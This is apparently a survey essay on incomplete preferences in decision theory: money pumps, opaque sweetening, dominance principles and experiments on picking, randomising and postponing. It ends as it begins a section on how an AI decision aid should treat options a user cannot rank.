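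Petersen is right that the gaps in her ranking remain, but Wentworth's description may fit any single series of choices, since a complete ranking can usually account for those choices afterwards. The difference matters much more for predicting what she might do than for explaining what she has already done.

If the job seeker does not foresee her later choices, she can be required to choose as if she ranked options that she can't rank. Suppose she picks B over A, expecting no further offers, and the recruiter then unexpectedly offers her A-minus. She must keep B, even though she can't rank it against A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A, which she turned down. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the new choices contain only outcomes she already knew about and chance events play no part.

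When new outcomes do appear, Petersen sets a limit on how far the gaps can close. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. She can then always choose freely among at least the best options from each group. For example, if she could rank cities against each other and careers against each other, but never a city against a career, she could always choose either the best city or the best career.

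This limit holds only if she can rank X against Z whenever she can rank X against Y and Y against Z. The job seeker doesn't meet that condition. A job with 26 on achievement and 2 on time beats both A and B, so she can rank it against each, but she can't rank A against B. The condition also fails for anyone who can't rank two options but could if one improved enough, which probably includes most people choosing between careers. How far the job seeker's gaps close depends on the quality of the jobs she turned down. After passing up A, she can no longer take A-minus, but she could still take a job with 10 on achievement and 4 on time, because A is not better than that job at every weight she accepts.

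## Choosing between gambles when outcomes do not compare

So far, the job seeker has usually known which job each choice would bring, but in practice she may have to accept a firm's offer before she learns which post it will give her. If she can rank every outcome, an offer that never turns out worse than its rival also gives her chances that are at least as good. This may not hold when she cannot rank some of the outcomes, and philosophers disagree about whether she should then compare the offers by how they would turn out or by the chances they give her.

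### Opaque sweetening

Suppose two firms each assign posts by the same toss of a fair coin. As before, B-minus is job B with one point less of time.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Soured | A-minus | B-minus |
| Full | B | A |

The full gamble gives her an even chance of job A or job B, and the soured gamble gives her an even chance of slightly worse versions of the same jobs, A-minus and B-minus. But if the coin lands heads, the full gamble gives her B and the soured one gives her A-minus. If it lands tails, they give her A and B-minus. She cannot rank the two jobs in either case.

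The problem comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010), and Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) retells his example. A coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds a ski holiday and which holds a beach holiday, and someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. The chooser cannot rank the holidays and does not know which one the dollar is with, so philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening.

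Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, set out the two principles that conflict here:

- **Stochastic dominance.** She must prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome X, it is at least as likely to give her something at least as preferred as X, and for some outcome it is more likely to.
- **Statewise maximality.** She need not prefer one gamble to another if, in every state of the world, she does not prefer what it gives her to what the other gives her.

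Both gambles offer a 50% chance of a job at least as good as A-minus and a 50% chance of one at least as good as B-minus. Only the full gamble offers any chance of a job as good as A or B, so stochastic dominance requires her to prefer it. Statewise maximality does not, because she does not prefer A to B-minus or B to A-minus.

### The case for the better chances

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) describes one of Hare's arguments, which adds a third gamble with A on heads and B on tails. This gamble beats the soured one whichever way the coin lands. It also gives her the same chances of A and B as the full gamble, with the sides of the coin swapped. Unless she cares which side of the coin goes with which job, she should be indifferent between the third gamble and the full one, and so should prefer the full gamble to the soured one.

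Hare's general rule, prospectism, requires her to prefer one gamble to another if its average value is higher on every admissible ranking. At every weight, the full gamble is worth 7 on average and the soured gamble 6.5.

Hare also argues that the chooser has a reason to take the full gamble and no reason to take the soured one. Doody illustrates this by imagining that the chooser must explain her choice afterwards. If she took the soured gamble, she could not justify it by saying that it might have brought her a job high on achievement, because the full gamble was just as likely to do so.

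Francis and Gustafsson look at the goods separately. The soured gamble gives her 9 more points of achievement than the full gamble on heads and 10 fewer on tails. It gives her 10 fewer points of time on heads and 9 more on tails. So the full gamble is better overall on each good she cares about, even though, whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the jobs the two gambles would give her.

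Their main argument uses the sure-thing principle. If two gambles give the same outcome in some states, she should rank them by the remaining states alone. They call a person coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she does not mind which of them goes with heads and which with tails. They claim that she should be coin-flip indifferent whenever one outcome is at least as good as the other on every good. Let E be a poor job that scores 1 on both goods. She should then be coin-flip indifferent between A and E, and between E and B. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

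| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | E |
| 2 | E | B | A |
| 3 | B | E | A |
| 4 | B | A | E |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both give B in state 2, and otherwise differ only by swapping A and E. She is indifferent between them.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both give A in state 3, and otherwise swap E and B. She is indifferent between them too.
3. Gambles 3 and 4 both give B in state 1, and otherwise swap E and A. Again she is indifferent.
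4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both give E in state 3, so she can ignore that state. The remaining difference is a swap of A and B, so she is coin-flip indifferent between A and B.

The rest follows as in Hare's argument. Someone could resist by denying that she should be coin-flip indifferent even between A and E. But A is better than E in every way, so incomparability can't justify the denial. Anyone who makes it gives up reasoning from chances in the most ordinary cases.

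### The case for permitting either gamble

In *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, Schoenfield (2014) imagines a donor who cannot rank a free-meals programme against a school arts programme. The donor must deliver the money in cash and knows that one office lies to the east and the other to the west, but not which is which. A traveller with a heavy suitcase is walking east and would like a lift. Prospectism requires the donor to drive east, but Schoenfield thinks the donor may go either way.

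Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a guide to value. If a person is certain that neither option will bring about more value than the other, a theory that still requires her to choose one of them does so for the sake of something she does not care about. Schoenfield compares such a theory to a doctor who insists on spinach over kale while knowing that neither is healthier. Likewise, the job seeker can be certain that the full gamble will not get her a job she prefers to the one she would have got from the soured gamble.

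Schoenfield responds to Hare's argument from reasons by suggesting that the donor's reason for going west may be to help whichever programme is in the west, which is not a reason to go east. This reply seems weak because the donor has a matching reason to help whichever programme is in the east, and still has the traveller to consider.

Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a principle like statewise maximality in 2014, partly by comparing it with the rule that a person may choose an option that is at least as good as its rivals in every state. Doody objects that options that tie in every state are the same in every way that matters to the chooser, while options that do not compare in any state can still differ in ways that matter.

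Francis and Gustafsson also reject an argument that appeals to full information. If the job seeker knew how the coin had landed, she would not prefer the full gamble, so it seems that she need not prefer it now. They reply that she cannot always adopt the attitudes she would have with full information. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and A-minus on tails, and another does the reverse. She should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though she knows that she will not be afterwards. A defender of the argument must explain why she may adopt her later lack of preference now but not her later lack of indifference.

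Doody rejects the arguments for statewise maximality but offers a different argument against prospectism. Suppose the chooser can pay ten cents for the box with the dollar, or roll a die for free. One number gives her the other box, and the other five give her the box with the dollar. If she rolls, she will get either the same holiday she would have got by paying, with ten cents more, or the other holiday, which she cannot rank against it. Prospectism requires her to pay, because 90 cents for certain is better than a five-in-six chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents. Doody concludes that she may roll, on the principle that a person may take an option that is sometimes better than every rival and never worse.

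This verdict leaves out the 90 cents she would lose if the unlucky number came up. The change of holiday favours neither option, because the other box is as likely to hold the ski holiday as the beach holiday. A one-in-six chance of losing 90 cents outweighs a five-in-six chance of gaining 10 cents.

### A cycle over three gambles

One might strengthen Doody's permission into a requirement, so that she must prefer a gamble that is sometimes better than another and never worse. Francis and Gustafsson show that this strict version produces a cycle:

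| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A | B | A-minus |
| G | A-minus | A | B |
| H | B | A-minus | A |

F has a better outcome than G in state 1, G has a better outcome than H in state 2, and H has a better outcome than F in state 3. In each comparison, there is a gap between the outcomes in the other two states. The strict rule therefore requires her to prefer F to G, G to H and H to F. This cycle exposes her to the money pump. Yet each gamble gives her the same one-in-three chance of each job, so someone who considers only those chances is indifferent among them.

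For this reason, Doody rejects the strict rule and keeps only the permission, which never forces a person into a bad series of trades. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Doody's reasons for permitting the choice are equally reasons to prefer it.

Lederman points out that statewise maximality also conflicts with the usual way of valuing gambles on a single good. Suppose one job scores 6 on time and, depending on a coin toss, 2 (heads) or 10 (tails) on achievement. Another scores 6 on achievement and 3 (heads) or 10 (tails) on time. If the job seeker is neutral about risk, the first gamble is as good as job C and the second is as good as C with an extra half point of time, so she should prefer the second. But on heads, the first job gives her 2 on achievement and 6 on time, while the second gives her 6 and 3. On tails, the first gives her 10 and 6, and the second 6 and 10. Both pairs are gaps,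 so statewise maximality does not require her to prefer the second gamble.

Hare described, but did not adopt, a rule called deferentialism, which respects statewise maximality and lets a person use a different admissible ranking in each state. The job seeker could give achievement a weight of 0.3 if she wins and 0.7 if she loses, and so refuse an even chance of gaining two points of achievement or losing one. The outcomes of that gamble differ only in achievement, so they can all be compared, and it is hard to see why uncertainty about how achievement compares with time should excuse the refusal.

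### The coin flip against C

Suppose she now has to choose between C and a coin flip that gives her A or B. The flip averages 7 on each good, while C gives 6. If she goes by averages, she must prefer the flip, even though she prefers neither A nor B to C.

Lederman thinks such a preference needs explaining. If she does not care about tossing coins for their own sake, her preference for a gamble should come from a preference for something she might win. His principle of negative dominance requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Her preference between the flip and C violates this principle. Her preference for the full gamble over the soured one does not, because she prefers A to A-minus, even though they come up on different sides of the coin. Negative dominance is therefore weaker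 than statewise maximality and compatible with stochastic dominance. Lederman (2023) adds in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that for complete preferences it is equivalent to a dominance principle that every plausible theory satisfies.

Lederman also finds it strange that a person could have no preference among jobs A, B and C but clearly prefer a coin flip between A and B to C. This seems less strange if one accepts E-admissibility, which already excludes C when all three jobs are on offer. Lederman rejects that rule because it violates expansion, an objection Seamus Bradley also makes.

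Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance because of an example about pay and holidays. A plain contract offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. A mystery contract offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery contract averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. Someone could reasonably prefer the plain contract to the mystery contract without preferring it to either of the mystery contract's possible results.

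### The conflict with independence

Negative dominance also conflicts with independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change how they rank. In Lederman's example, Mira collects matchsticks and marbles. She values each additional matchstick as much as the last, and likewise each additional marble. She is neutral about risk, but cannot rank some trades between the two. In the table, each pair gives her change in matchsticks and then in marbles, and a four-sided die decides which change she gets.

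| Die | Original game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | −4, 0 | −4, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| 4 | 0, −4 | 4, −4 |

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as keeping what she has, and so is the same bet on marbles. The original game combines the two bets, so by independence she is indifferent between playing it and keeping what she has.
2. The improved game adds four marbles to one result and four matchsticks to another. She therefore prefers it to keeping what she has.
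3. Results 2 and 3 of the improved game differ only in matchsticks, so together they are as good as losing two matchsticks and gaining four marbles for certain. Results 1 and 4 differ only in marbles, and are as good as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles.
4. By independence, the improved game is as good as a coin flip between those two trades. So she prefers the coin flip to keeping what she has.

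But Mira prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, so her preference violates negative dominance. A person with gaps can take one of three positions:

| Position | Full or soured gamble | Coin flip or C | What she must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewise maximality | Either | Either | Stochastic dominance, independence and the usual value of gambles on one good |
| Negative dominance with stochastic dominance | Full | Either | Independence |
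| Averages on every admissible ranking | Full | Coin flip | Statewise maximality and negative dominance |

Lederman proves that the middle position is consistent. On his version, a person values a gamble at its average when she can rank all its possible outcomes, but not otherwise. However, it is hard to explain why independence should fail. It would most plausibly fail at the last step of Mira's argument, yet Mira considers each half of the game exactly as good as the trade that replaces it. The usual argument for rejecting independence is that people may reasonably dislike risk, but Mira is neutral about risk.

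Someone who ranks gambles by averages must explain how a gamble can be better than C when neither of its prizes is. If gaps in the ranking are due to vagueness, as Broome thinks, there is a good explanation. At every weight either A or B is better than C, so it is definite that one of them is better, although not which one. Someone who thinks the jobs are truly incomparable cannot give this explanation.

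The gaps in the job seeker's ranking come from a range of weights, so she has good reason to go by averages if her scores capture everything she cares about. Lederman objects that averaging loses the information that a high score on one good always comes with a low score on the other. But as with E-admissibility, if she values balance, her scores should already include it.

### Whether the conflict counts against gaps

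A person without gaps can satisfy all these principles at once, which might suggest that gaps are the problem. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, develop this into a general argument. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and remain so if the artist's life is slightly better. Two lotteries settle the lives of two people:

| Person | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
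|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Artist | Banker | Better artist | Banker |
| Second | Banker | Artist | Better artist | Banker |

Each person has better chances in lottery 2, so a principle the paper calls personal good implies that lottery 2 is better overall. But lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while lottery 2 produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are incomparable, neither outcome of lottery 2 seems better than one of each. Negative dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better. So if both principles are true, the two lives cannot be incomparable. With further assumptions, the argument extends to incomparability between existing and never existing, and between populations that trade total welfare against equality.

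Someone who believes in gaps could reject personal good. Egalitarians already reject it because it ignores whether people end up equal, but that objection has no special connection with gaps. Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to reject negative dominance. Under their weaker replacement, lottery 2 can be better than lottery 1 only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of lottery 2 is better than some outcome of lottery 1. Lottery 2 meets this condition here. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, two better artists beat one of each, and if it is worse, two bankers do. The coin flip against C also meets the condition.

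They also show that personal good and negative dominance can conflict even without gaps, when there is no upper limit on population size. In their example, everyone who exists has a two-in-three chance of a good life under one lottery, but only a one-in-three chance under another. Yet total welfare is always negative under the first lottery and always positive under the second. At least one of the two principles therefore has exceptions unrelated to incomparability, which weakens the argument against gaps.

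Lederman regards his own puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness. He thinks whether one life is better than another depends on what the lives contain, such as friendship and achievement, not on how convenient the answer is for people who face gambles. Similarly, he argues, even if it is hard to say which of two casino bets is worth more, that casts no doubt on how we compare bundles of dollar bills.

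The statewise principle implies negative dominance, so Schoenfield and others who accept the principle cannot avoid the argument of *Share the Sugar* by rejecting negative dominance. To maintain that some lives cannot be ranked against each other, they would probably have to deny that a lottery is better overall when it gives everyone better chances.

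## How people settle a choice between unranked options

Maximality allows the job seeker to take A, B or C, and E-admissibility allows A or B, but she still has to sign one contract. People in her position pick an option arbitrarily, toss a coin, keep what they already have, put off the decision or commit to one option. Economists have used some of these behaviours to test whether people have gaps in their preferences, because someone who found the options equally good would often act differently.

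### Picking

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the standard account of picking in their 1977 article *Picking and Choosing*. A person picks, in their sense, when she can't take everything, is indifferent among the options, and would rather have any of them than none. A shopper facing identical cans of soup has a good reason to take a can but no reason to take one can over another, and she would be foolish to wait for such a reason.

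The job seeker also prefers each of her jobs to none. If more thought won't rank them, she gains nothing by waiting for a deciding reason, so she may as well pick. But she isn't indifferent, which makes picking harder to accept. She gives up ten points of achievement if she takes B, whereas the shopper loses nothing by taking the left-hand can. Many people want to be able to say why they gave up something that large. That is understandable, but if her values don't rank the jobs, any explanation of why B was better will be false.

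If people pick arbitrarily when they have no preference, they should sometimes choose differently when asked again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that, in many experiments, people often make different choices when they face the same risky options repeatedly. But changing tastes and mistakes would produce the same pattern, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that people are picking arbitrarily.

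### Tossing a coin

A person who flips a coin to decide doesn't have to justify her selection, and the flip gives both options an equal chance. She still has to pick which option is heads.

A coin can also attract someone whose ranking has no gaps. A flip between A and B is worth 7 on average at every weight, while either job alone may be worth as little as 5. Someone who ranks all options by their worst value would therefore prefer the flip to either job and would pay for it. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva found that people who faced the same decision several times were often willing to pay a small sum to have it made at random. This shows that people like to randomise, but not that they have gaps in their rankings.

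In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) used a random device to distinguish options that people cannot rank from options they value equally. Participants could bet on either of two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. They knew the mixture in the first urn, which changed over 21 rows from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The mixture in the second urn was unknown to them and stayed the same. In each row they could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

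Suppose a participant is indifferent between the unknown urn and a 40% chance of winning. If her ranking is complete and transitive, she must prefer a 45% chance to the unknown urn, because 45% is better than 40%. She can therefore be indifferent in at most one row. If she leaves the decision to the device in several rows, a small improvement in the chance of winning has not settled the comparison, as in the small-improvement argument.

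| Known urn compared with | Participants analysed | Used the random device at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, €15 prize | 35 | 48% |
| €7.50 for certain | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn, €20 prize | 38 | about 60% |

The second comparison is a control. If people used the device repeatedly because they were careless or didn't care about differences of five balls, they should have done so here too. The third tests whether people hesitate over higher known odds when the unknown urn's prize goes up, as someone who thinks that urn gives her between a 33% and a 47% chance should. Participants did use the device more often when the known chance was 55% or 60%. They also used it in more rows overall, 2.6 on average against 2.1, but this difference was not statistically significant.

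The samples were small. In the first comparison, Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 of 55 participants for making a plainly inferior choice in the first or last row, but including them gave similar results.

A more serious problem is that some people with complete rankings also like mixing the two urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, report more cautiously that about half the participants violated the combination of completeness and a further principle, roughly that mixing two bets with the same certain amount doesn't change their order. Rejecting the further principle instead of completeness could also explain these choices. A later experiment therefore charged a small price for the randomising device. Of the people who had used it more than once, half would never pay and about a third always would. The first group behaved as people with incomplete rankings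 should, since the device is no better for them than picking an option arbitrarily. The second group seems to value randomising for its own sake.

### Keeping what one has

A third habit is to keep what one has unless one prefers something else. The economist Truman Bewley built this habit into a theory of choice under unknown probabilities. The job seeker turns down B if she already works at A, and A if she already works at B. The habit is easy to follow, avoids the cost of moving and protects her from the simple money pump. However, it would make her miss A-plus if she could reach that job only through B. It also makes her job depend on where she happened to start.

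If people keep what they have when they can't rank it against an alternative, they should ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Suppose someone prefers a mug to any sum below £3, prefers any sum above £6 to the mug, and can't rank the mug against the sums in between. She will pay no more than £3 for it, but if she owns it, she won't sell it for less than £6. Such differences between buying and selling prices are common, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that studies measuring the imprecision of people's preferences have given mixed results on whether it contributes much to them. People may also dislike losing things even when they can rank the options, so reluctance to trade is weak evidence that they can't.

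### Postponing

Postponing a choice makes sense when a person expects to learn something that will let her rank the options. If she expects to be just as torn next week, it only delays the decision. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) models someone who doesn't expect to become able to rank the options and finds being unable to rank them unpleasant. Given two such options, x and y, she would rather have only x available than both, and she would also rather have only y than both. Neither temptation nor fear of regret explains both preferences. A dieter tempted by cake, for example, may prefer a menu of salad alone to one with salad and cake, but would still rather have both than cake alone.

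This person doesn't mind being unable to rank options they would never choose. In the paper's example, a vegetarian can't rank chicken against turkey, but adding turkey to a menu that already has chicken and a vegetarian dish doesn't make the menu worse for her, because she wouldn't order either meat. Adding a second vegetarian dish that she can't rank against the first would make it worse.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether people would give up a small gain to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash. Participants could commit at once to the lottery with slightly larger prizes, commit at once to a slightly larger sum, or keep both original options open and decide a week later. Someone who prefers the lottery should take the improved lottery. Someone who finds the two equally good should take either improved version, since both are better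 than what she could get by waiting. On the researchers' interpretation, only a person who can't rank the two would give up the improvement to wait. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

Cettolin and Riedl object that this interpretation assumes a link between having a gap and wanting flexibility. A participant with a complete ranking might wait because she thinks she may need cash next week. The test can also miss gaps. The person Arlegi and colleagues describe would take an improved option immediately, because she doesn't expect waiting to help.

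Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested postponement with real goods at the University of St Andrews. Participants saw 26 menus, each offering two to five headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in brand and features. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it, and one in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had postponed on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

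The analysis covered 282 people across both experiments, 154 of whom could postpone choosing. About 35% of those 154 did so at least once, and those who did postponed on nearly half the menus. Among people who could postpone, 71% never violated the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), compared with 57% of those who had to choose. This difference in consistency was significant only in the combined data from the two experiments.

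The participants also filled in a questionnaire about how decisive they were. The table gives the proportion of the most decisive third and of the least decisive third who never violated WARP.

| | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being able to postpone made a large difference to indecisive people but almost none to decisive people. We would expect this if indecisive people pick arbitrarily when they have to choose, and pick differently from one menu to the next.

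The researchers then compared two models of the people who postponed. In one, a person has a complete ranking and always chooses the best headset. In the other, she has an incomplete but transitive ranking, chooses the best option on a menu if there is one, and otherwise postpones. The second model fitted better for 81% of these people, and it fitted 30% of them perfectly. For example, one participant chose headset V over W and Y, and also chose Z over them, but postponed whenever V and Z were both on the menu. A ranking that leaves only V and Z unranked against each other explains all of these decisions.

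Not all postponing came from gaps, however. The first experiment included menus with only one headset, so there was nothing to compare. Of the 147 people in the postponing group who passed a quiz on the instructions, 58 postponed on at least one of these menus. The main analysis excluded these 58, although the results were stronger with them included. They may have been curious, bored or confused, and others may have postponed on larger menus for similar reasons. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could postpone and people who had to choose.

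### Committing

Chang thinks people who face a hard choice can create a reason to choose one option instead of picking arbitrarily. She distinguishes reasons that come from the world, such as the salary or hours of a job, from reasons that a person creates by an act of will. When the reasons from the world leave two options on a par, a person can commit to one of them. The commitment is a new reason to choose that option, and may make it the one she has most reason to choose. Chang says that people who end up with an option without committing to it are drifting.

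Chang uses love as her main model of how commitments create reasons. When people commit to a partner, the partner's needs become reasons for them in a way that a stranger's equally serious needs are not. In her view, the commitment itself is the source of these reasons, whereas a promise gives people a reason only because a general rule already requires them to keep promises.

Chang holds that a commitment can create a reason to choose an option only when the given reasons do not settle the choice. This answers the objection that, if wanting a reason were enough to have one, a person could justify any choice by committing to it first. The job seeker's commitment to B can give her a reason to choose it as long as A and B are unranked. If A's employer raised A's achievement score to 26, A would be better than B under every weight she accepts, and committing to B would not make it the right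 choice.

This limits how much a commitment can justify, but she can still commit to either job when neither ranks above the other. She could commit to B on Monday and A on Tuesday, and so have most reason to take a different job each day. A commitment she can drop whenever she likes hardly settles anything, and if she can't drop it, we need to know what binds her to it. It is also unclear why she commits to B rather than A. Any reason for doing so existed before the commitment and should already have counted, and without one, committing to B is no different from picking it arbitrarily.

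A defender of commitment can reply that commitments matter mostly for what comes afterwards. Someone who commits to B for the sake of her family will turn down weekend work and rent a flat near her parents, and these choices fit together, whereas someone who merely picked B has no reason to make them. This seems right, but it supports commitment more as a way of living with a choice than as a reason for making it. Moss proposes that a person should identify with one of her admissible rankings, which gives a similar benefit without requiring that the will create reasons.

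None of the experiments on gaps tests Chang's view directly, but one result from the headset experiments may bear on it. Among people who had to choose from every menu, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. People who could postpone didn't improve in this way. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that the first group learned what they liked by thinking about it, but these people may instead have formed preferences by choosing and then kept to them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

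### Asking people what they cannot rank

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they are unsure. In the usual choice list, a person compares a lottery with a rising series of cash amounts, and the researcher records the point at which she switches to the cash. This method assigns everyone a single switching point, even people who don't have one. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer instead let people say in each row that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the cash, or unsure. Anyone who was unsure over several rows then gave a best estimate of the switching point, which the researchers used to pay them. This method produces a range instead of a point, but participants had no financial reason to report the range honestly, because any other range containing the same estimate would have paid the same.

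Agranov and Ortoleva tried to solve this by letting people set the probability of receiving each option, in steps of 0.1. Many people randomised over wide ranges of cash amounts. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledged that complete preferences that violate independence would also explain this. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered another design, in which people can defer some of their choices in each list, and the deferred rows mark the range.

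Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found a way to reward honest "don't know" answers. Across several versions of an online experiment, more than 1,300 people compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a certain future date. One bet, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her answers, then paid her according to what the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw. People could also say that they were indifferent or that they didn't know which bet they preferred, and the estimate ignored any question they answered with "don't know". This gave them a reason to say "don't know" when another answer would misrepresent their tastes.

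In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but this answer made up only about 3% of all responses and about 7% of responses from people who ever used it. They took longest over these questions, which suggests that they weren't skipping them out of laziness. The bets they couldn't rank also tended to be relatively far apart, whereas we would expect ties between similar bets. When the options were more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported not knowing rose to 76%.

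The same people also answered a version of the questions that didn't let them say they were indifferent or didn't know. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and gaps and ties they had reported in the other version accounted for about a third of these violations. And 95% of them stated a strict preference in one version and the opposite preference in the other at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as gaps that people reveal indirectly, which is a generous reading because a single slip in the whole experiment puts a person in the 95%.

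Nielsen and Rigotti also looked at whether the gaps come from uncertainty about how likely an event is or about how much risk to take. Among people unsure of the probability that the word would be a verb, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told people the probability, the same proportion reported gaps. People's uncertainty about their own tastes therefore seems to matter more than their uncertainty about the odds.

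This result may be compatible with Cettolin and Riedl's control, although the two appear to conflict. In the control, almost nobody used the random device repeatedly when comparing a known chance with certain cash. But if people can't rank about 3% of pairs, a list of 21 rows will contain fewer than one such pair on average, and their test detects these pairs only if they span at least two rows.

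*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026) argues for asking about indifference and conflict separately. In its example, an interview participant has to decide whether a kidney should go to a patient who would live ten more years and has one dependant or to one who would live twenty more years and has none. If the interviewer insists on an answer, a choice made despite conflict looks the same as a firm judgement. Someone who reports indifference would accept either outcome, while someone who reports conflict finds the question morally difficult.

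A less direct method infers gaps in a person's ranking from inconsistencies in their ordinary choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* reanalyses an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in a different event, and participants knew the probability of only one event. Only 20 of the 154 made choices that a complete and transitive ranking could explain. The others all violated WARP at least once, and the median was four violations. The paper interprets these violations as signs of incompleteness, because anyone who always chooses the best option from a complete ranking satisfies WARP.

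Inconsistent choices are weak evidence of incomplete preferences here. Someone with a complete ranking who sometimes misjudges a budget will also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), and participants had no way to report that they couldn't rank two portfolios. The errors needn't be large, since shrinking each budget by 3.6% removes every violation for the median person. A more informative comparison is with 168 people who knew all three probabilities. Their median was also four violations, which fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that uncertainty about the odds is not the main source of gaps in people's rankings.

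### Noise, difficulty and inattention

Random error explains much of the inconsistency in these experiments, but it doesn't explain why people used the random device repeatedly for the unknown urn and not for the certain payment. It also doesn't easily explain why some people reversed their preferences on the same questions that others said they couldn't answer. Errors are most likely when two options are almost tied, but the bets that people couldn't rank were relatively far apart.

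Alternatively, people may have complete rankings but find some comparisons hard. One health insurance plan may be better for someone than another even if she can't tell which from their prices, doctors and exclusions. Testing small improvements can't rule this out, because an improvement that would break a tie may not make a complicated comparison easier. More information should help, however. In the first headset experiment, participants knew that they could try the headsets before their final choice. In the second, participants got no new information but postponed about as often. This suggests that people weren't postponing to learn more, although postponing cost twice as much in the first experiment, which may have hidden a difference.

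Recent studies estimate how hard comparisons are from the proportion of people who choose each option. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows that these estimates can be wrong when people have different tastes. In one experiment that Si reanalyses, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If choice proportions depended only on how much better one snack is than another, the last figure should be above 84%. A researcher might conclude that KitKat is hard to compare with fruit snacks, but differing tastes could also produce this pattern.

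But we could get exactly these proportions even if everyone had a complete ranking, never made a mistake and found no comparison hard. This would happen if 58% of people ranked KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks; 23% ranked fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's; 16% ranked fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat; and 3% ranked KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

In both experiments, one on snacks and the other on judging how similar images are, Si found that differences between people explained the data better than differences in difficulty. Si does not rule out that some comparisons are hard. Proportions of 90%, 90% and 60%, for example, could not come from differences in taste alone, but they could come from one person who finds the third comparison difficult. The result is a reason not to infer difficulty, or gaps, from choices pooled across people. It is a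 weaker objection to the experiments of Cettolin and Riedl, Costa-Gomes and colleagues, and Nielsen and Rigotti, because their main evidence is that individual people used a random device, postponed choosing or contradicted themselves.

Inattention could also make people postpone a choice. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, model a shopper who notices each attribute of a product only some of the time. Under one of their rules, a product gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first. Suppose she is choosing among three products with two attributes, which she notices 60% and 90% of the time. If a different product ranks first on each attribute, she buys nothing 78% of the time.

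She may buy nothing even when she has no gap. Under the same rule, if one product is the best on all ten attributes and she notices each attribute 90% of the time, she buys it only about 35% of the time. In this model, how often a person postpones depends on how the rule combines attributes. Under the paper's other rule, which also gives credit for second place, the shopper in the first example buys nothing only 25% of the time.

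The headset experiments partly test this explanation. People postponed no more often when they had five headsets to choose from than when they had two, so the extra options didn't overwhelm them. But the researchers used the same five product descriptions throughout, so they could not test whether people postpone more when each option has more attributes.

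## Which rule an AI decision aid should follow

A job seeker who cannot fully rank her offers may turn to a decision aid, software that helps people choose. Its designer has to decide how it should treat offers she cannot rank against each other. It could rank them by a rule of its own, or it could remove the jobs she has reason to reject and let her choose among the rest. Most current systems have no way to record that two offers are unranked, so they rank them by default.

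### What current systems do

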